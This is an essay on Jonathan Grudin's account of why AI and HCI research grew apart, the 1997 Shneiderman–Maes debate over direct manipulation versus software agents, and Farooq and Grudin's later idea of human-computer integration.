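# Jonathan Grudin on Intelligent Agents, Direct Manipulation and Human-Centered AI

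## Grudin's account of why AI and HCI grew apart

Jonathan Grudin is an American researcher and historian of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In a series of histories that began in 2005, he asked why HCI researchers had so little to do with researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), although both groups worked on computers and intelligent behavior, often in the same university departments. He attributed this to differences in the two fields' goals, sponsors, machines and time scales, and to their competition for money and talent. The history is relevant to a long argument over whether software should act on a person's behalf or stay under that person's direct control. The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated this question in public in 1997.

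According to his website, Grudin studied mathematics and physics, earned a master's degree in mathematics, and completed a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of California, San Diego in 1981. He worked as a programmer and later a software engineer at Wang Laboratories, which made office computers, and spent three years at MCC, a research consortium that American companies founded in the 1980s with a strong focus on AI. He then taught at the University of California, Irvine, and worked at Microsoft from 1998 until he retired in December 2022. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) recalls working in AI groups as an HCI person at Wang, MIT, MCC and Microsoft, and being puzzled by the separation between the two fields.

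CHI (computer-human interaction) is the computer-science branch of HCI, and Grudin mostly means CHI when he writes "HCI" in the 2009 essay. It is centered on SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) special interest group that runs the annual CHI conference. Direct manipulation is an interface style in which users act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the result at once. A software agent is a program to which a user delegates a task and which can act without waiting for a command. Automation means having a machine do a task in place of a person, while augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do.

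### Goals, sponsors and machines

Grudin's essay, subtitled "Two Fields Divided by a Common Focus", starts with the fields' different goals. AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while CHI researchers wanted to improve applications as they came into wide use. The AI goal was distant, so AI research needed sponsors who could wait, which governments did until they lost patience. CHI drew its support and much of its inspiration from companies that sold mass-market products and wanted results soon.

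Grudin had drawn this contrast before, in his 2006 magazine column "Turing Maturing". The blog post *About AI and HCI* quotes a passage from the column in which he attributes the fields' different priorities, methods and standards of assessment to their funding, which came from government for AI and from industry for CHI. In notes on his own publications, Grudin calls the 2009 essay an elaboration of that column.

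Hardware also kept the two fields apart. AI programs needed mainframes and later costly workstations, while CHI researchers kept to machines that many people could afford. Grudin (2012), in *A Moving Target*, a chapter for a handbook of HCI, explains that this gap lasted for decades even as prices fell, because AI researchers used better chips to get the high computing power they needed for less money, while HCI researchers used them to get more power at the same low price. The gap shrank only once an ordinary machine could run some AI programs.

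Grudin also considers whether people use a computer by choice, which he calls discretionary use, or because a job requires it. An airline clerk has to use the reservation system, but a traveler can book a flight elsewhere. The AI products of the 1980s went mostly to people who, like the clerk, had to use them. Few people chose to use Intellect, a program that let users query a database in ordinary English, and its main customer was the government.

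Human factors, an older discipline with roots in military and industrial engineering, studied people who had no choice about using a system. Its specialists trained their subjects and ran controlled experiments to detect small gains, because saving a few seconds matters on a task that operators repeat all day. CHI researchers studied newcomers who could choose not to use a system, and they could usually find a design's worst faults by having a handful of people try it. The American and British governments funded a good deal of research on making speech systems and expert systems usable, but this was human factors research and did little to bring AI and CHI together.

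### Two ideas of intelligence

Alan Turing, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and many other founders of AI began as mathematicians. Mathematicians can derive a great deal from a few axioms and rules, and early AI researchers favored problems of that kind, such as proving theorems and playing chess or checkers. McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that the field began "as a branch of computer science and not as a branch of psychology". If intelligence is the accurate application of clear rules to a small set of symbols, then a computer, which can apply rules without tiring, already has most of what intelligence requires, and ambiguity suggests a mistake.

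Grudin argues that human intelligence constantly has to deal with ambiguity. He describes a central tenet of HCI: nobody can design an interaction of any complexity from formal rules alone, so designers must test their interfaces on people early and often.

Grudin's own material suggests that the contrast between logic and ambiguity describes CHI after about 1985 better than CHI at its founding. Both AI and HCI claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human behavior, as founders. In 1983 Newell co-wrote *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, a landmark of early CHI, and two years later he and Stuart Card argued for turning the psychology of the interface into a hard science. Many psychologists in early CHI hoped for a comprehensive theory built on formal experiments. According to Grudin, that hope faded after graphical interfaces succeeded in the mid-1980s, because color,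 sound, icons and windows gave designers far more options than anyone could test one by one.

### Why interface research looked pointless

In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Ten years later *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, one that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". His colleagues thought that was too soon and suggested fifteen years.

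HCI researchers at the time were improving screen layouts, command names and text editors. Anyone who believed the forecasts had good reason not to do such work, because a machine that understood people would not need well-chosen command names and could solve any interface design problems that remained. Grudin, a student in 1970, believed the *Life* article. He concluded that machines would soon do all the useful work, and moved from physics to mathematics and from politics to literature.

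Nicholas Negroponte of MIT supplied an argument for the same program. He observed that applying a procedure without regard to context is risky, and concluded that a machine must understand the context before it acts, which would require speech, senses and a model of the person it was talking to. Grudin agrees about the risk but rejects the conclusion, because a person who understands the context can guide the machine. The risk does not arise as long as the computer remains that person's tool. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who directed much of the early government money to AI, had allowed in 1960 that people might work in partnership with computers for 10 to 500 years before intelligent machines arrived.

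The expectation returned in the 1980s, when AI researchers and the press regularly announced that speech and ordinary language would soon be the main way to communicate with computers. This made research on any other way seem like a waste of effort. Grudin reports that the MCC consortium rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity, a small example of how the belief affected which research was done.

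### The boom of the 1980s and the winter of the 1990s

Grudin organizes his history around AI winters, periods when funding and interest fall after promises have failed, and the summers between them. The cycle he documents best began in 1981, when Japan launched its "Fifth Generation" AI effort. The US Congress relaxed antitrust law so that competing companies could found MCC. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose yearly budget reached $400 million (in 2009 dollars) in 1988. The researchers it funded promised an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battlefield management system. European and British programs together spent more than $200 million a year on AI from 1984, and 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in 1985.

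The research community grew accordingly. Between 4,000 and 5,000 people attended the conference of AAAI, the main American AI society, each year from 1986 to 1988. Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) counted 817 papers submitted to that year's conference, about twice as many as in 1984.

By Grudin's count, DARPA had spent $2 billion by the end of the decade and had none of the three systems. That total overstates the spending on AI itself. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a scholarly history of the initiative, describes a ten-year, billion-dollar program that also paid for computer architectures and gallium arsenide chips. Inflation accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

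DARPA cut its funding for AI. Products that were supposed to understand ordinary language failed in the market, and so did the makers of LISP machines, workstations built for the programming language that most AI researchers used. AAAI attendance dropped below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, and fell to slightly under 1,000 by 2009, a loss of at least three-quarters from the peak. Over the same years, many computer science departments added HCI to their core curricula and hired HCI faculty, and the number of HCI graduate students grew while the number in AI fell. Grudin gives no counts for these changes in hiring and enrollment, though his firsthand account is some evidence for them.

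### Did the fields really compete?

Grudin argues that HCI thrived when interest in AI declined because the decline freed up resources. He presents his account as a social history of the forces acting on the two fields, not a history of their ideas, and says that history is more about adopting a perspective than being right or wrong. In the 2012 chapter, he adds that historians of computing who lived through the events, as he did, bring "rich insights and questionable objectivity".

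Some of his evidence does show resources moving from one field to the other. In 1960, after the first AI programs had disappointed, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for two very large computers. A graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, got access and built Sketchpad, the first program with a graphical user interface. During the boom of the 1980s, MCC hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, and put them on projects that included AI-oriented research. In the same years, the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, a leading HCI journal of the time, turned toward AI.

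In one of his best-documented cases, however, AI and HCI did compete for funding, but an AI winter reduced HCI's share, the opposite of what his theory predicts. When DARPA pulled out around 1990, AI researchers scrambled for money elsewhere, and the National Science Foundation redirected much of its budget for human interaction research to AI topics. A program manager there told Grudin he was proudest of doubling the funds for natural language understanding.

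Grudin's point about sponsors also makes it harder to believe that the two fields competed for funding. If governments paid for AI and industry paid for CHI, a cut to one field's budget did not automatically add to the other's. He lists six influential HCI laboratories that formed during the AI winter of the 1970s, and four of them belonged to companies: Xerox, IBM, Digital and Bell. He does not trace their money to abandoned AI projects. Rivalry is more plausible over things both fields drew on, such as students, faculty posts and press attention.

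It is also uncertain how severe the AI winter of the 1970s was. Grudin points to the Lighthill Report of 1973, after which British funding nearly vanished, and to the end of a large American speech-understanding program in 1975. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the label "AI winter" for this period. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, describes AI organizations and conference attendance growing through the decade, and in lecture slides he gives the membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI as 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 in 1978. They may both be right, since Grudin looks at funding and Haigh at participation. But with the group's membership nearly tripling in five years, it is not obvious that AI was losing talent to HCI. The winter after the 1980s is better established, and Haigh's series of columns, which includes *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, has one on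 that period with "AI in Winter" in its title.

Cheap computers explain much of HCI's growth without reference to AI. Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, but it sold poorly until the following year, when models with four times the memory could run a graphical interface properly. The machine then became the standard platform for desktop publishing. Computer scientists joined what had been mostly a group of psychologists, and in the late 1980s computer science departments began adding HCI to their curricula. All this happened while AI was still booming. SIGCHI was founded in 1982, and its first conference, in 1983, drew more than 1,000 people. Its membership peaked in 1992, early in the AI winter, but conference attendance kept rising until 2001.

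LISP machines lost their market partly because LISP ran nearly as well on cheaper computers, and Grudin singles out the Macintosh. Falling hardware prices could therefore have hurt part of the AI business while helping HCI. In that case, HCI would have risen as AI declined even if the two fields had never competed for money. In *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, Grudin (2011) makes successive waves of new hardware a central theme and notes that earlier histories of HCI had not examined it. Competition probably did sharpen the separation, and it helps explain the ill feeling, but falling computer prices are a much more convincing main cause of HCI's rise.

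Grudin's own emphasis moved somewhat in this direction. His 2012 chapter covers HCI research in four disciplines, and he mainly tries to explain why they never merged. He now calls discretionary use the "major differentiator" and only later brings in competition for resources as "another factor". He still says that HCI thrives on resources freed by a decline in AI, but his explanation relies less on that older claim.

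### The forecast of 2009

The 2009 essay ends optimistically, again because of hardware. Storage, processing and network access had become so cheap that machine learning could run on a standard PC or reach users through a web browser. CHI researchers had always turned to a technology when it began to spread. They largely ignored graphical interfaces while these ran only on expensive machines, and took them up once the Macintosh sold well. Grudin expected the same with AI, and called greater interaction between the fields "all but inevitable".

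Grudin pointed to signs that the two fields were drawing closer. Conferences had held events on "usable AI" in 2008 and 2009, and the ACM was about to launch a journal on interactive intelligent systems. Recommender systems, which suggest products or articles based on what other people liked, had come out of research that appeared in both AI and CHI venues. AI researchers were picking up basic HCI skills, and more HCI researchers were using AI techniques. He had noted many of the same trends in the 2006 column, but added that few people yet published in both fields.

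Grudin's forecast depended on researchers keeping exaggerated claims about machine intelligence out of their work, because such claims annoyed neighboring fields and eventually drove sponsors away. He thought the last hurdle might be finding a place to meet. Conferences had become so selective that they no longer built communities, and many prominent HCI researchers were leaving computer science departments for schools of information, farther from their AI colleagues.

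## The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, in the middle of the AI winter, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software directly or hand tasks over to it. They met in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI 97) and in March at CHI 97 in Atlanta. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. Maes had founded the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory and was a founder of Firefly Network, which sold agent technology. The main record is the transcript that Shneiderman and Maes published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), which mostly follows the January session. The organizers of CHI 97 told the press in *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997) that the debate was likely to have a huge impact on interface design,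 but admitted that successful agents were "very rare today".

### Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe what successful systems of the time had in common. In his IUI 97 paper, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he sets out three principles. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay visible. Users move things or press labeled buttons instead of typing commands with a complex syntax. Every operation is quick, incremental and reversible, and its effect appears immediately. In the debate, he gave a figure of 100 milliseconds for each update. People are less anxious and more willing to explore when they can see at once whether an action has helped and can undo it if it has not.

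Shneiderman thought that most interfaces made poor use of human vision. A typical screen held about 40 icons in two or three windows, and he wanted 4,000 items or more, arranged so that people could see all the possibilities and find their way among them.

FilmFinder, a program from Shneiderman's laboratory, shows 1,500 films as colored points. A point's horizontal position shows the film's year, its vertical position shows the film's popularity in video-store rentals, and its color shows the type of film. Users drag sliders to remove films that are too long or too old, and the display changes as they drag. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear, and clicking one opens a card with details. Users never have to describe the film they want in words or guess what the program will do next.

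A display for the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice plotted 4,700 offenders aged 10 to 19. The horizontal axis showed their age, and the vertical axis the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many more cases than the department had expected were well over the limit. The researchers also noticed some yellow lines, which they took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that the lines were drug busts, in which the police had brought in youths from a single county on the same day, all for possessing narcotics.

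Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second. The yellow lines are good evidence that people notice things they were not looking for, but weaker evidence against agents, since nobody at the debate wanted to take such displays away. An audience member told Shneiderman that his presentation, though lovely, seemed "entirely beside the point".

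Shneiderman used the demonstrations to argue that users feel in control when they start from an overview, zoom in, filter out what they do not need and then ask for details. Because they feel in control, he said, they can be responsible for what they decide.

He valued predictability for the same reason. In his paper, he considers software that adapts by itself, for example by adding advanced items to a menu as the user gets faster. The user has to stop and see what has changed, and may worry about what will change next or how to get the old menu back. Asking for permission first would interrupt the user's work. Shneiderman thought people avoided such systems, and gave the example of pilots who switch off automatic piloting devices.

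He accepted automation but wanted users to specify it themselves, as drivers do when they tune a car radio and hold down a button to store the station. He doubted that programs could reliably infer what people wanted. One attempt, Allen Cypher's EAGER, watched for repeated sequences of actions and showed a small smiling cat when it was ready to take over. Cypher tested it on seven people and had success with two specific tasks, but Shneiderman reports that the approach was difficult to generalize.

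### Maes's case for software agents

Maes defined a software agent by four properties. It is personalized, meaning it has information about a user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can offer something the user did not ask for. It keeps running while the user does other things, and it adapts as the user's interests change. She avoided the terms "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent". She compared her software to a travel agent who knows a client's preferences and buys the client a ticket.

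Maes argued that computing had outgrown direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, a typical computer had one user, who had put every file in its place, and nothing changed unless that user changed it. The Web was unstructured and changed all the time, so she thought it was impossible to visualize. Professional users were also giving way to consumers who could not program their video recorders. And people were using computers for so many tasks that they had to delegate some of them, as a busy professor delegates work to students.

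Maes's group had built several agents. Henry Lieberman's Letizia collected keywords from the Web pages a person visited and followed links ahead of the reader to find other pages on the same subjects. Firefly learned a person's taste in entertainment and recommended new films. Yenta looked through people's e-mail and files for unusual interests and introduced users who shared them.

Kasbah was a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. Maes's group had tested it with 200 people and was preparing an experiment across MIT, a community of 15,000. In Maes's example, a user wants to sell a CD of U2's *The Joshua Tree*. The user tells the agent to sell it within two months, to ask for $12 at first and go no lower than $9, and to bargain hard, lowering the price only near the deadline. The agent then negotiates with buyers or their agents, so its owner does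 not have to spend time on a ten-dollar sale.

This example avoids one of Shneiderman's main objections. The owner states the price range, the deadline and the strategy, so the agent does not have to infer what the owner wants. The owner gives up control only over the details of the negotiation. The risk is also small, because if the agent bargains badly, the owner gets $9 instead of $12 or still has the CD. Shneiderman's doubts apply much more directly to Letizia and Firefly, which had to infer people's interests from their behavior.

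Maes also answered a complaint, which she attributed mainly to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that agents make their users dumb. She accepted that people who never repair their own cars will not learn about cars. She did not mind, as long as a mechanic was always available, because she wanted to learn about other things.

### Replies and concessions

In the debate, Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it. She said an agent uses an application much as a person does, and people still need a good interface for whatever they want to do themselves. She added that most agents had no human face and did not converse in ordinary language. Most of the commercially successful ones relied on machine learning or instructions from users rather than traditional AI techniques such as knowledge representation and inference.

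Maes was bolder in her position statement for the CHI session than on stage. In the statement, which appears in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), she wrote that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". She predicted a social revolution in which almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a few privileged people had. The two positions could be compatible if delegation took over some tasks and left the rest to direct manipulation, but the written one suggests a much larger decline in direct manipulation than she defended on stage.

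Shneiderman emphasized such differences. He quoted an older text in which Maes imagined agents as living entities on the screen, with facial expressions, and said he was ready to collaborate with "the new Pattie". Maes replied that he was quoting her group's work on animated characters, which had nothing to do with software agents. Shneiderman also said that he had searched the Firefly website for agents and found only a lovely direct manipulation interface. Maes answered that an agent was still at work there, monitoring people's preferences and telling them, unasked, about other users they might want to talk to.

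Shneiderman had already conceded "half a point" before Maes gave these answers. He distinguished the interface, which users want to be predictable, from a level "below the table", where adaptive algorithms might be useful. People who save a file can count on getting it back, even though the computer constantly adjusts how it stores data on the disk. Drivers turn the key and step on the gas, and the car goes, regardless of what the engine's computer is doing about the temperature and fuel mixture.

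These comparisons do not fit Firefly very well. A saved file comes back exactly as its owner left it, but recommendations are useful largely because they include things the user would not have thought of. Shneiderman nevertheless praised collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. He must therefore have wanted predictable controls more than predictable results, a much weaker demand that Firefly could meet.

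Maes described how the two approaches might combine. An agent could watch which films a person chose in FilmFinder and highlight the parts of the display most likely to interest them. She thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they worked on different problems. He designed for professionals who used well-organized data, and she designed for people with little training who spent a couple of hours a week on the Web.

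### What still divided them

They still disagreed about how much people want to delegate. Maes said that she would not fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for engine repair, and that people looking for a film sometimes want to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion. Shneiderman believed that users want to feel they did the job themselves, "not some magical agent".

Shneiderman and Maes both made claims about what users want, but neither cited a study comparing agents with direct manipulation. This is especially awkward for Shneiderman, who ended by calling for tests with real users doing real tasks. He reported that people found information faster with displays like FilmFinder than with natural-language queries, but a natural-language query system is not an agent. Each was probably right about some tasks. Few people would enjoy haggling over a CD for two months, and an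 investigator looking for something odd in 4,700 cases has good reason to examine them personally.

Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures caused by programmers or operators. He wanted designers to let users monitor and supervise their agents, and complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why the problem was any different for agents than for other software.

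An incident at CHI 97 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with that camera, and almost all of his pictures were useless because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman accepted some of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the direct user, along with the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback. This fits his view that people, not machines, are responsible, but it leaves open how much blame each party deserves.

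They also differed over whether interfaces should be modeled on how people deal with each other. Shneiderman thought not, arguing that software that imitates a person misleads its designers, deceives its users and is harder to predict. He listed failures such as chatty bank machines and Microsoft's Bob, a program with cartoon helpers. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible, yet she explained agents almost entirely by comparing them to people, such as mechanics, travel agents and personal assistants. Her comparisons were about how people divide work, and did not require agents to have faces or hold conversations. Shneiderman distrusted even these comparisons, saying that words like "agent", "expert" and "smart" mislead designers, who then leave out important parts of the interface.

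### Speech, language and costly mistakes

Shneiderman and Maes mostly agreed about speech. Shneiderman said people had been hoping for 25 years that speech would solve the problems of user interfaces. He expected it to remain useful only in niches, such as helping disabled users or people whose hands and eyes are busy. Maes had not used speech in her research, because the systems often failed to understand her accent. She too saw it mainly as an extra channel for people whose hands were occupied. Shneiderman was just as skeptical about natural-language interfaces in general. Programs that let people query a database or run a spreadsheet in English had disappeared from the market, while direct manipulation had survived.

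For some years the evidence was mixed. In his 2012 chapter, Grudin quotes a 2003 account by the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus, whose military users refused any system that required speech recognition. But in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) pointed out that people increasingly used speech recognition on phones and in cars, and argued that HCI researchers had given up on natural language too early.

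Lieberman was right about that. Chatbots have since made ordinary sentences one of the most common ways to use a computer. Shneiderman described the market of 1997 accurately, but its failures were a poor basis for predicting how language software would develop. He also argued that speaking a command takes up short-term and working memory, which people need for solving problems, while pointing interferes much less. Better speech recognition does not remove that interference, though people who type their requests may largely avoid it.

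Maes limited her own work to tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting Web pages. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing, so she had chosen applications in which they did not have to. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

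Developers have since gone well past the limit that Maes set for herself, and agents now write and change software that many people depend on. Her reason for caution still applies, because agents still make mistakes. A useless Web page wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but a faulty change to a program can affect everyone who uses it. It is therefore still sensible to check an agent's work more closely when an error would do more harm.

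### Grudin's omission and Lieberman's account

Grudin does not recount the debate in his 2009 essay. He names Maes among the researchers on recommender systems who published in both AI and CHI venues, and in a note in his reading list, he credits her with bringing this line of work to the HCI community's attention. He writes that IUI, one of the debate's two venues, moved toward AI rather than CHI when it resumed in 1997, four years after its first meeting, although SIGCHI was a cosponsor. The conference also drew more people from Europe and Asia.

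The 2012 chapter does not discuss the debate either. In it, Grudin mentions Shneiderman's early research on the psychology of programming and his founding of the Maryland laboratory in 1983, but cites nothing by Maes.

The omission is understandable in a social history, since Shneiderman and Maes were arguing about ideas. The debate also fits poorly into Grudin's contrast between AI and CHI. Maes built consumer software for the Web and had helped start a company to sell it. Chris Ahlberg, who had developed FilmFinder with Shneiderman, had turned it into a commercial product called Spotfire. By Grudin's criteria, both debaters look like CHI researchers, because they used affordable machines and their products could reach the market soon. Maes's untrained consumers were even more like CHI's typical discretionary users than the officials who handled juvenile cases were. Differences in sponsors,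 hardware and time scales therefore explain little of the disagreement between Maes and Shneiderman.

Lieberman treats the disagreement between Shneiderman and Maes as central. In the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Grudin's essay, he wrote that researchers had historically disagreed about whether "intelligence" or "direct manipulation" was the better way to make interfaces effective and easy to use. He was hardly neutral, since by 2009 he headed the Software Agents Group that Maes had founded. He had also taken part in the argument himself, co-writing *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (1999), a paper for a conference on the Web, with Shneiderman, Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues.

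Lieberman's essay replies to Shneiderman's argument about predictability. He argues that ordinary software is already hard to predict, and asks whether anyone can tell exactly where Microsoft Word will place a picture. For complex programs, he would rather ask whether the behavior is reasonable. He adds that learning and knowledge of a subject might even make software more predictable. The Word example shows that direct manipulation programs often fall short of Shneiderman's standard, but it doesn't show that users are happy about this, and those who have struggled to position a picture may well side with Shneiderman.

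Lieberman is more convincing when he describes a trade-off between control and convenience. The right balance depends on the task and on how much risk a user will accept. A program could start with little AI and add more as the user comes to trust it. He mentions several projects in which predictive software confused people at first but became much more usable after the developers added explanations and better feedback. Maes had asked for the same thing on a slide in 1997, when she said that users must be able to understand an agent and never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written that slide himself.

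Lieberman and Grudin both expected AI and HCI to come together, but for different reasons. Grudin's main reason was cheap hardware. Shneiderman and Maes already worked with affordable machines in 1997, but they still disagreed about what people should use them for.

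## Grudin's position: from tools to partners

Grudin addressed the question of user control almost twenty years after Shneiderman and Maes debated it, and he moved partly toward Maes's position. In his 2009 essay he had argued that a computer poses no danger while it is a tool used by someone who understands the context. By 2016 he thought that much software was no longer a tool in that sense. That year he and Umer Farooq, then a research manager at Microsoft, published *Human-Computer Integration*, a cover story for the ACM magazine *Interactions* (Farooq and Grudin, 2016). They argued that the era of human-computer interaction was giving way to one of integration, a partnership in which people and software both "act with autonomy". In 2017 Grudin published a history of HCI titled *From Tool to Partner*.

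The statements of 2009 and 2016 are consistent. In 2009 Grudin called computers safe on the condition that they were tools, and by 2016 he believed that a growing share of software no longer met that condition. He therefore needed another reason to think that partners would be safe, and the 2016 article gives only part of one.

### Licklider's timetable

Farooq and Grudin took the idea of partnership from J. C. R. Licklider, who borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds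 to see what they showed.

Licklider wanted computers to take over this clerical work. He also wanted them to respond quickly enough for people to explore a problem by trial and error before they could state it exactly. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

Farooq and Grudin (2017), in *Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration*, credit Licklider with forecasting three phases: human-computer interaction, human-computer symbiosis and ultra-intelligent machines. This simplifies a passage in which Licklider discussed dates. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Farooq and Grudin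 treat the five years of development as the era of interaction. In their view, that era lasted fifty years, and the symbiosis, which they call integration, had begun by the time they wrote.

If the second phase began around 2010, Licklider's range would put its end between 2020 and 2510. Farooq and Grudin favored the later end of that range. They wrote that the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, "has receded ever further into the future".

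Their remark had some historical support. Leading AI researchers had expected such machines by 1980, and then by 1985. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec estimated 30 to 40 years, as Grudin had noted in his 2009 essay. But by 2016 those dates, 2029 to 2039, were getting closer. The remark looks even weaker in 2026. Forecasts differ by decades, but some leading researchers now expect machines to match people at most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, the era of partnership will have lasted about twenty years, much closer to Licklider's 10 than his 500.

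### From commands to initiative

Farooq and Grudin write that for decades people and computers interacted by stimulus and response. Someone loaded a deck of cards, typed a command or clicked an icon, and the computer responded and then waited. They argue that the most dramatic change since then, which users could not see, was in what the computer does when nobody is interacting with it. For example, a browser may prepare a page that the user seems likely to open next.

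They explain the difference between interaction and integration with two cooks. In the interaction example, a working couple hires a cook, specifies the week's menu and later eats the meals. In the integration example, one spouse does the cooking. His wife wants burgers, but he has noticed that the ingredients for a stir-fry are close to their use-by dates. He makes the sauces, gets her to chop the vegetables and asks how spicy the dish should be. This is integration because the two negotiate and each may know something the other does not.

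Farooq and Grudin describe a continuum between interaction and integration, which they illustrate with a restaurant. A diner who orders from the menu gives a command. A waiter who mentions that the trout is especially good takes some initiative, though the diner still decides. When a regular customer asks the owner-chef to choose something good, they call it a partnership.

Farooq and Grudin use "partnership" both for the couple at home, who both have a say in the meal, and for the regular customer, who hands over the whole decision, much as Maes's users handed the sale of a CD to an agent. Their continuum therefore shows how much initiative the software takes, but not how much say the user keeps.

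Farooq and Grudin also describe a day in the life of Arya, an invented office worker, using only technology that existed in 2016. Her alarm rings at 6:44, 16 minutes before the time she set, because bad weather means she must leave earlier for a meeting. They say that she still decides what to do with this information, but the alarm has already woken her. Her e-mail program ranks messages partly by her relationship with the sender. On the freeway she lets the car drive while she skims a newspaper, until sunlight on the wet road obscures the lane markings and a dashboard signal alerts her to take control.

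The car is an awkward example for Grudin. A driver reading a newspaper doesn't understand the context when she has to take over, so the arrangement fails his own 2009 test. Farooq and Grudin suggest that the car could detect drooping eyelids and give her the distance to a rest area or coffee shop. That might keep her awake, but it would not show her what the traffic around her is doing.

The car also differs from what Licklider had in mind. He distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully and which left people to do whatever could not be automated. The distinction is blurred, since he expected people in a symbiosis to handle rare situations too. But he wanted computers to help people work out what the question was, which neither the car nor the alarm does. Farooq and Grudin could announce in 2016 that symbiosis had arrived partly because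 they set a lower standard for it than Licklider did.

### TurboTax and shared control

Their main real-world example is TurboTax, a tax-preparation program from the American company Intuit. The version for the 2015 tax year began by asking users how they felt about doing their taxes. It then asked for earlier tax records, accounting data and background information. Users could then continue with the questions or go straight to filling in the forms.

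Farooq and Grudin were interested in how control moves back and forth between the user and the program. At one moment the user makes the decisions, and at another the user acts as an assistant, tracking down information for the program. The program gathers facts about the user and does the math, whereas interface designers had traditionally thought of the user as the one who learns. The program can also catch mistakes, for example by checking a dependent's date of birth against the social security number. Farooq and Grudin proposed that it might also alert people when a refund should have arrived.

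TurboTax is a good example of shared control, because people who dislike the questions can go to the forms. It is a weaker example of autonomy, because Intuit's developers refined the questions over years and the program does nothing until a user opens it. Shneiderman could probably have accepted most of it in 1997. Farooq and Grudin wrote as long-time users with no direct knowledge of how Intuit worked, and they reported no study of how well the program worked for other people.

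Their advice on evaluation has a firmer basis because it draws on Grudin's earlier research on software for groups. Researchers in that field had found that laboratory studies were less useful for understanding a group whose behavior develops over time. Farooq and Grudin argue that a single person using TurboTax can now present the same difficulty, because the software and the person affect each other's behavior. Usage data record what people did and when, but seldom why, so Farooq and Grudin want developers to also use slower methods, such as observing people over long periods.

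*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) cites the continuum as an expression of the view that agents and direct manipulation complement each other, but finds no clear guidance for design in it. The paper relies instead on an older framework that grades how much of a task a machine takes over.

On automation versus augmentation, Grudin ended up between the two sides of the 1997 debate. He accepted software that acts without being asked, even while its user sleeps, which went well beyond Shneiderman's preference for automation that users specify themselves. But he wanted the person to stay involved. In most of his and Farooq's examples, someone is still there to chop the vegetables, find the tax records or take the wheel. They also insist that integration extends interaction rather than replacing it. They give no rule for who should prevail when the person and the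 software disagree.

### Whose partner?

Farooq and Grudin acknowledged some of the risks. When software seems considerate in one situation, people may assume it is considerate in general, as a person often would be. But the software may have little information about closely related matters. Goals can also conflict. A website's owners may want to keep visitors engaged, while the visitors want to complete a quick transaction and leave. Farooq and Grudin write that anyone who treats the computer as a partner "may have to take sides". They call for research on the problem but don't say which side to take.

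This conflict already appears in Arya's day. She starts seeing advertisements in French, which she does not understand, after connecting with members of a French team on social media. She also gets advertisements for weight loss, and wonders whether her fitness watch is communicating with advertisers. Farooq and Grudin count the selection of these advertisements as an example of integration. But the husband in their kitchen example will eat the stir-fry too, while an advertising service acts for whoever pays for the advertisements. Calling them both partners obscures this difference, which is the one that matters most to the user.

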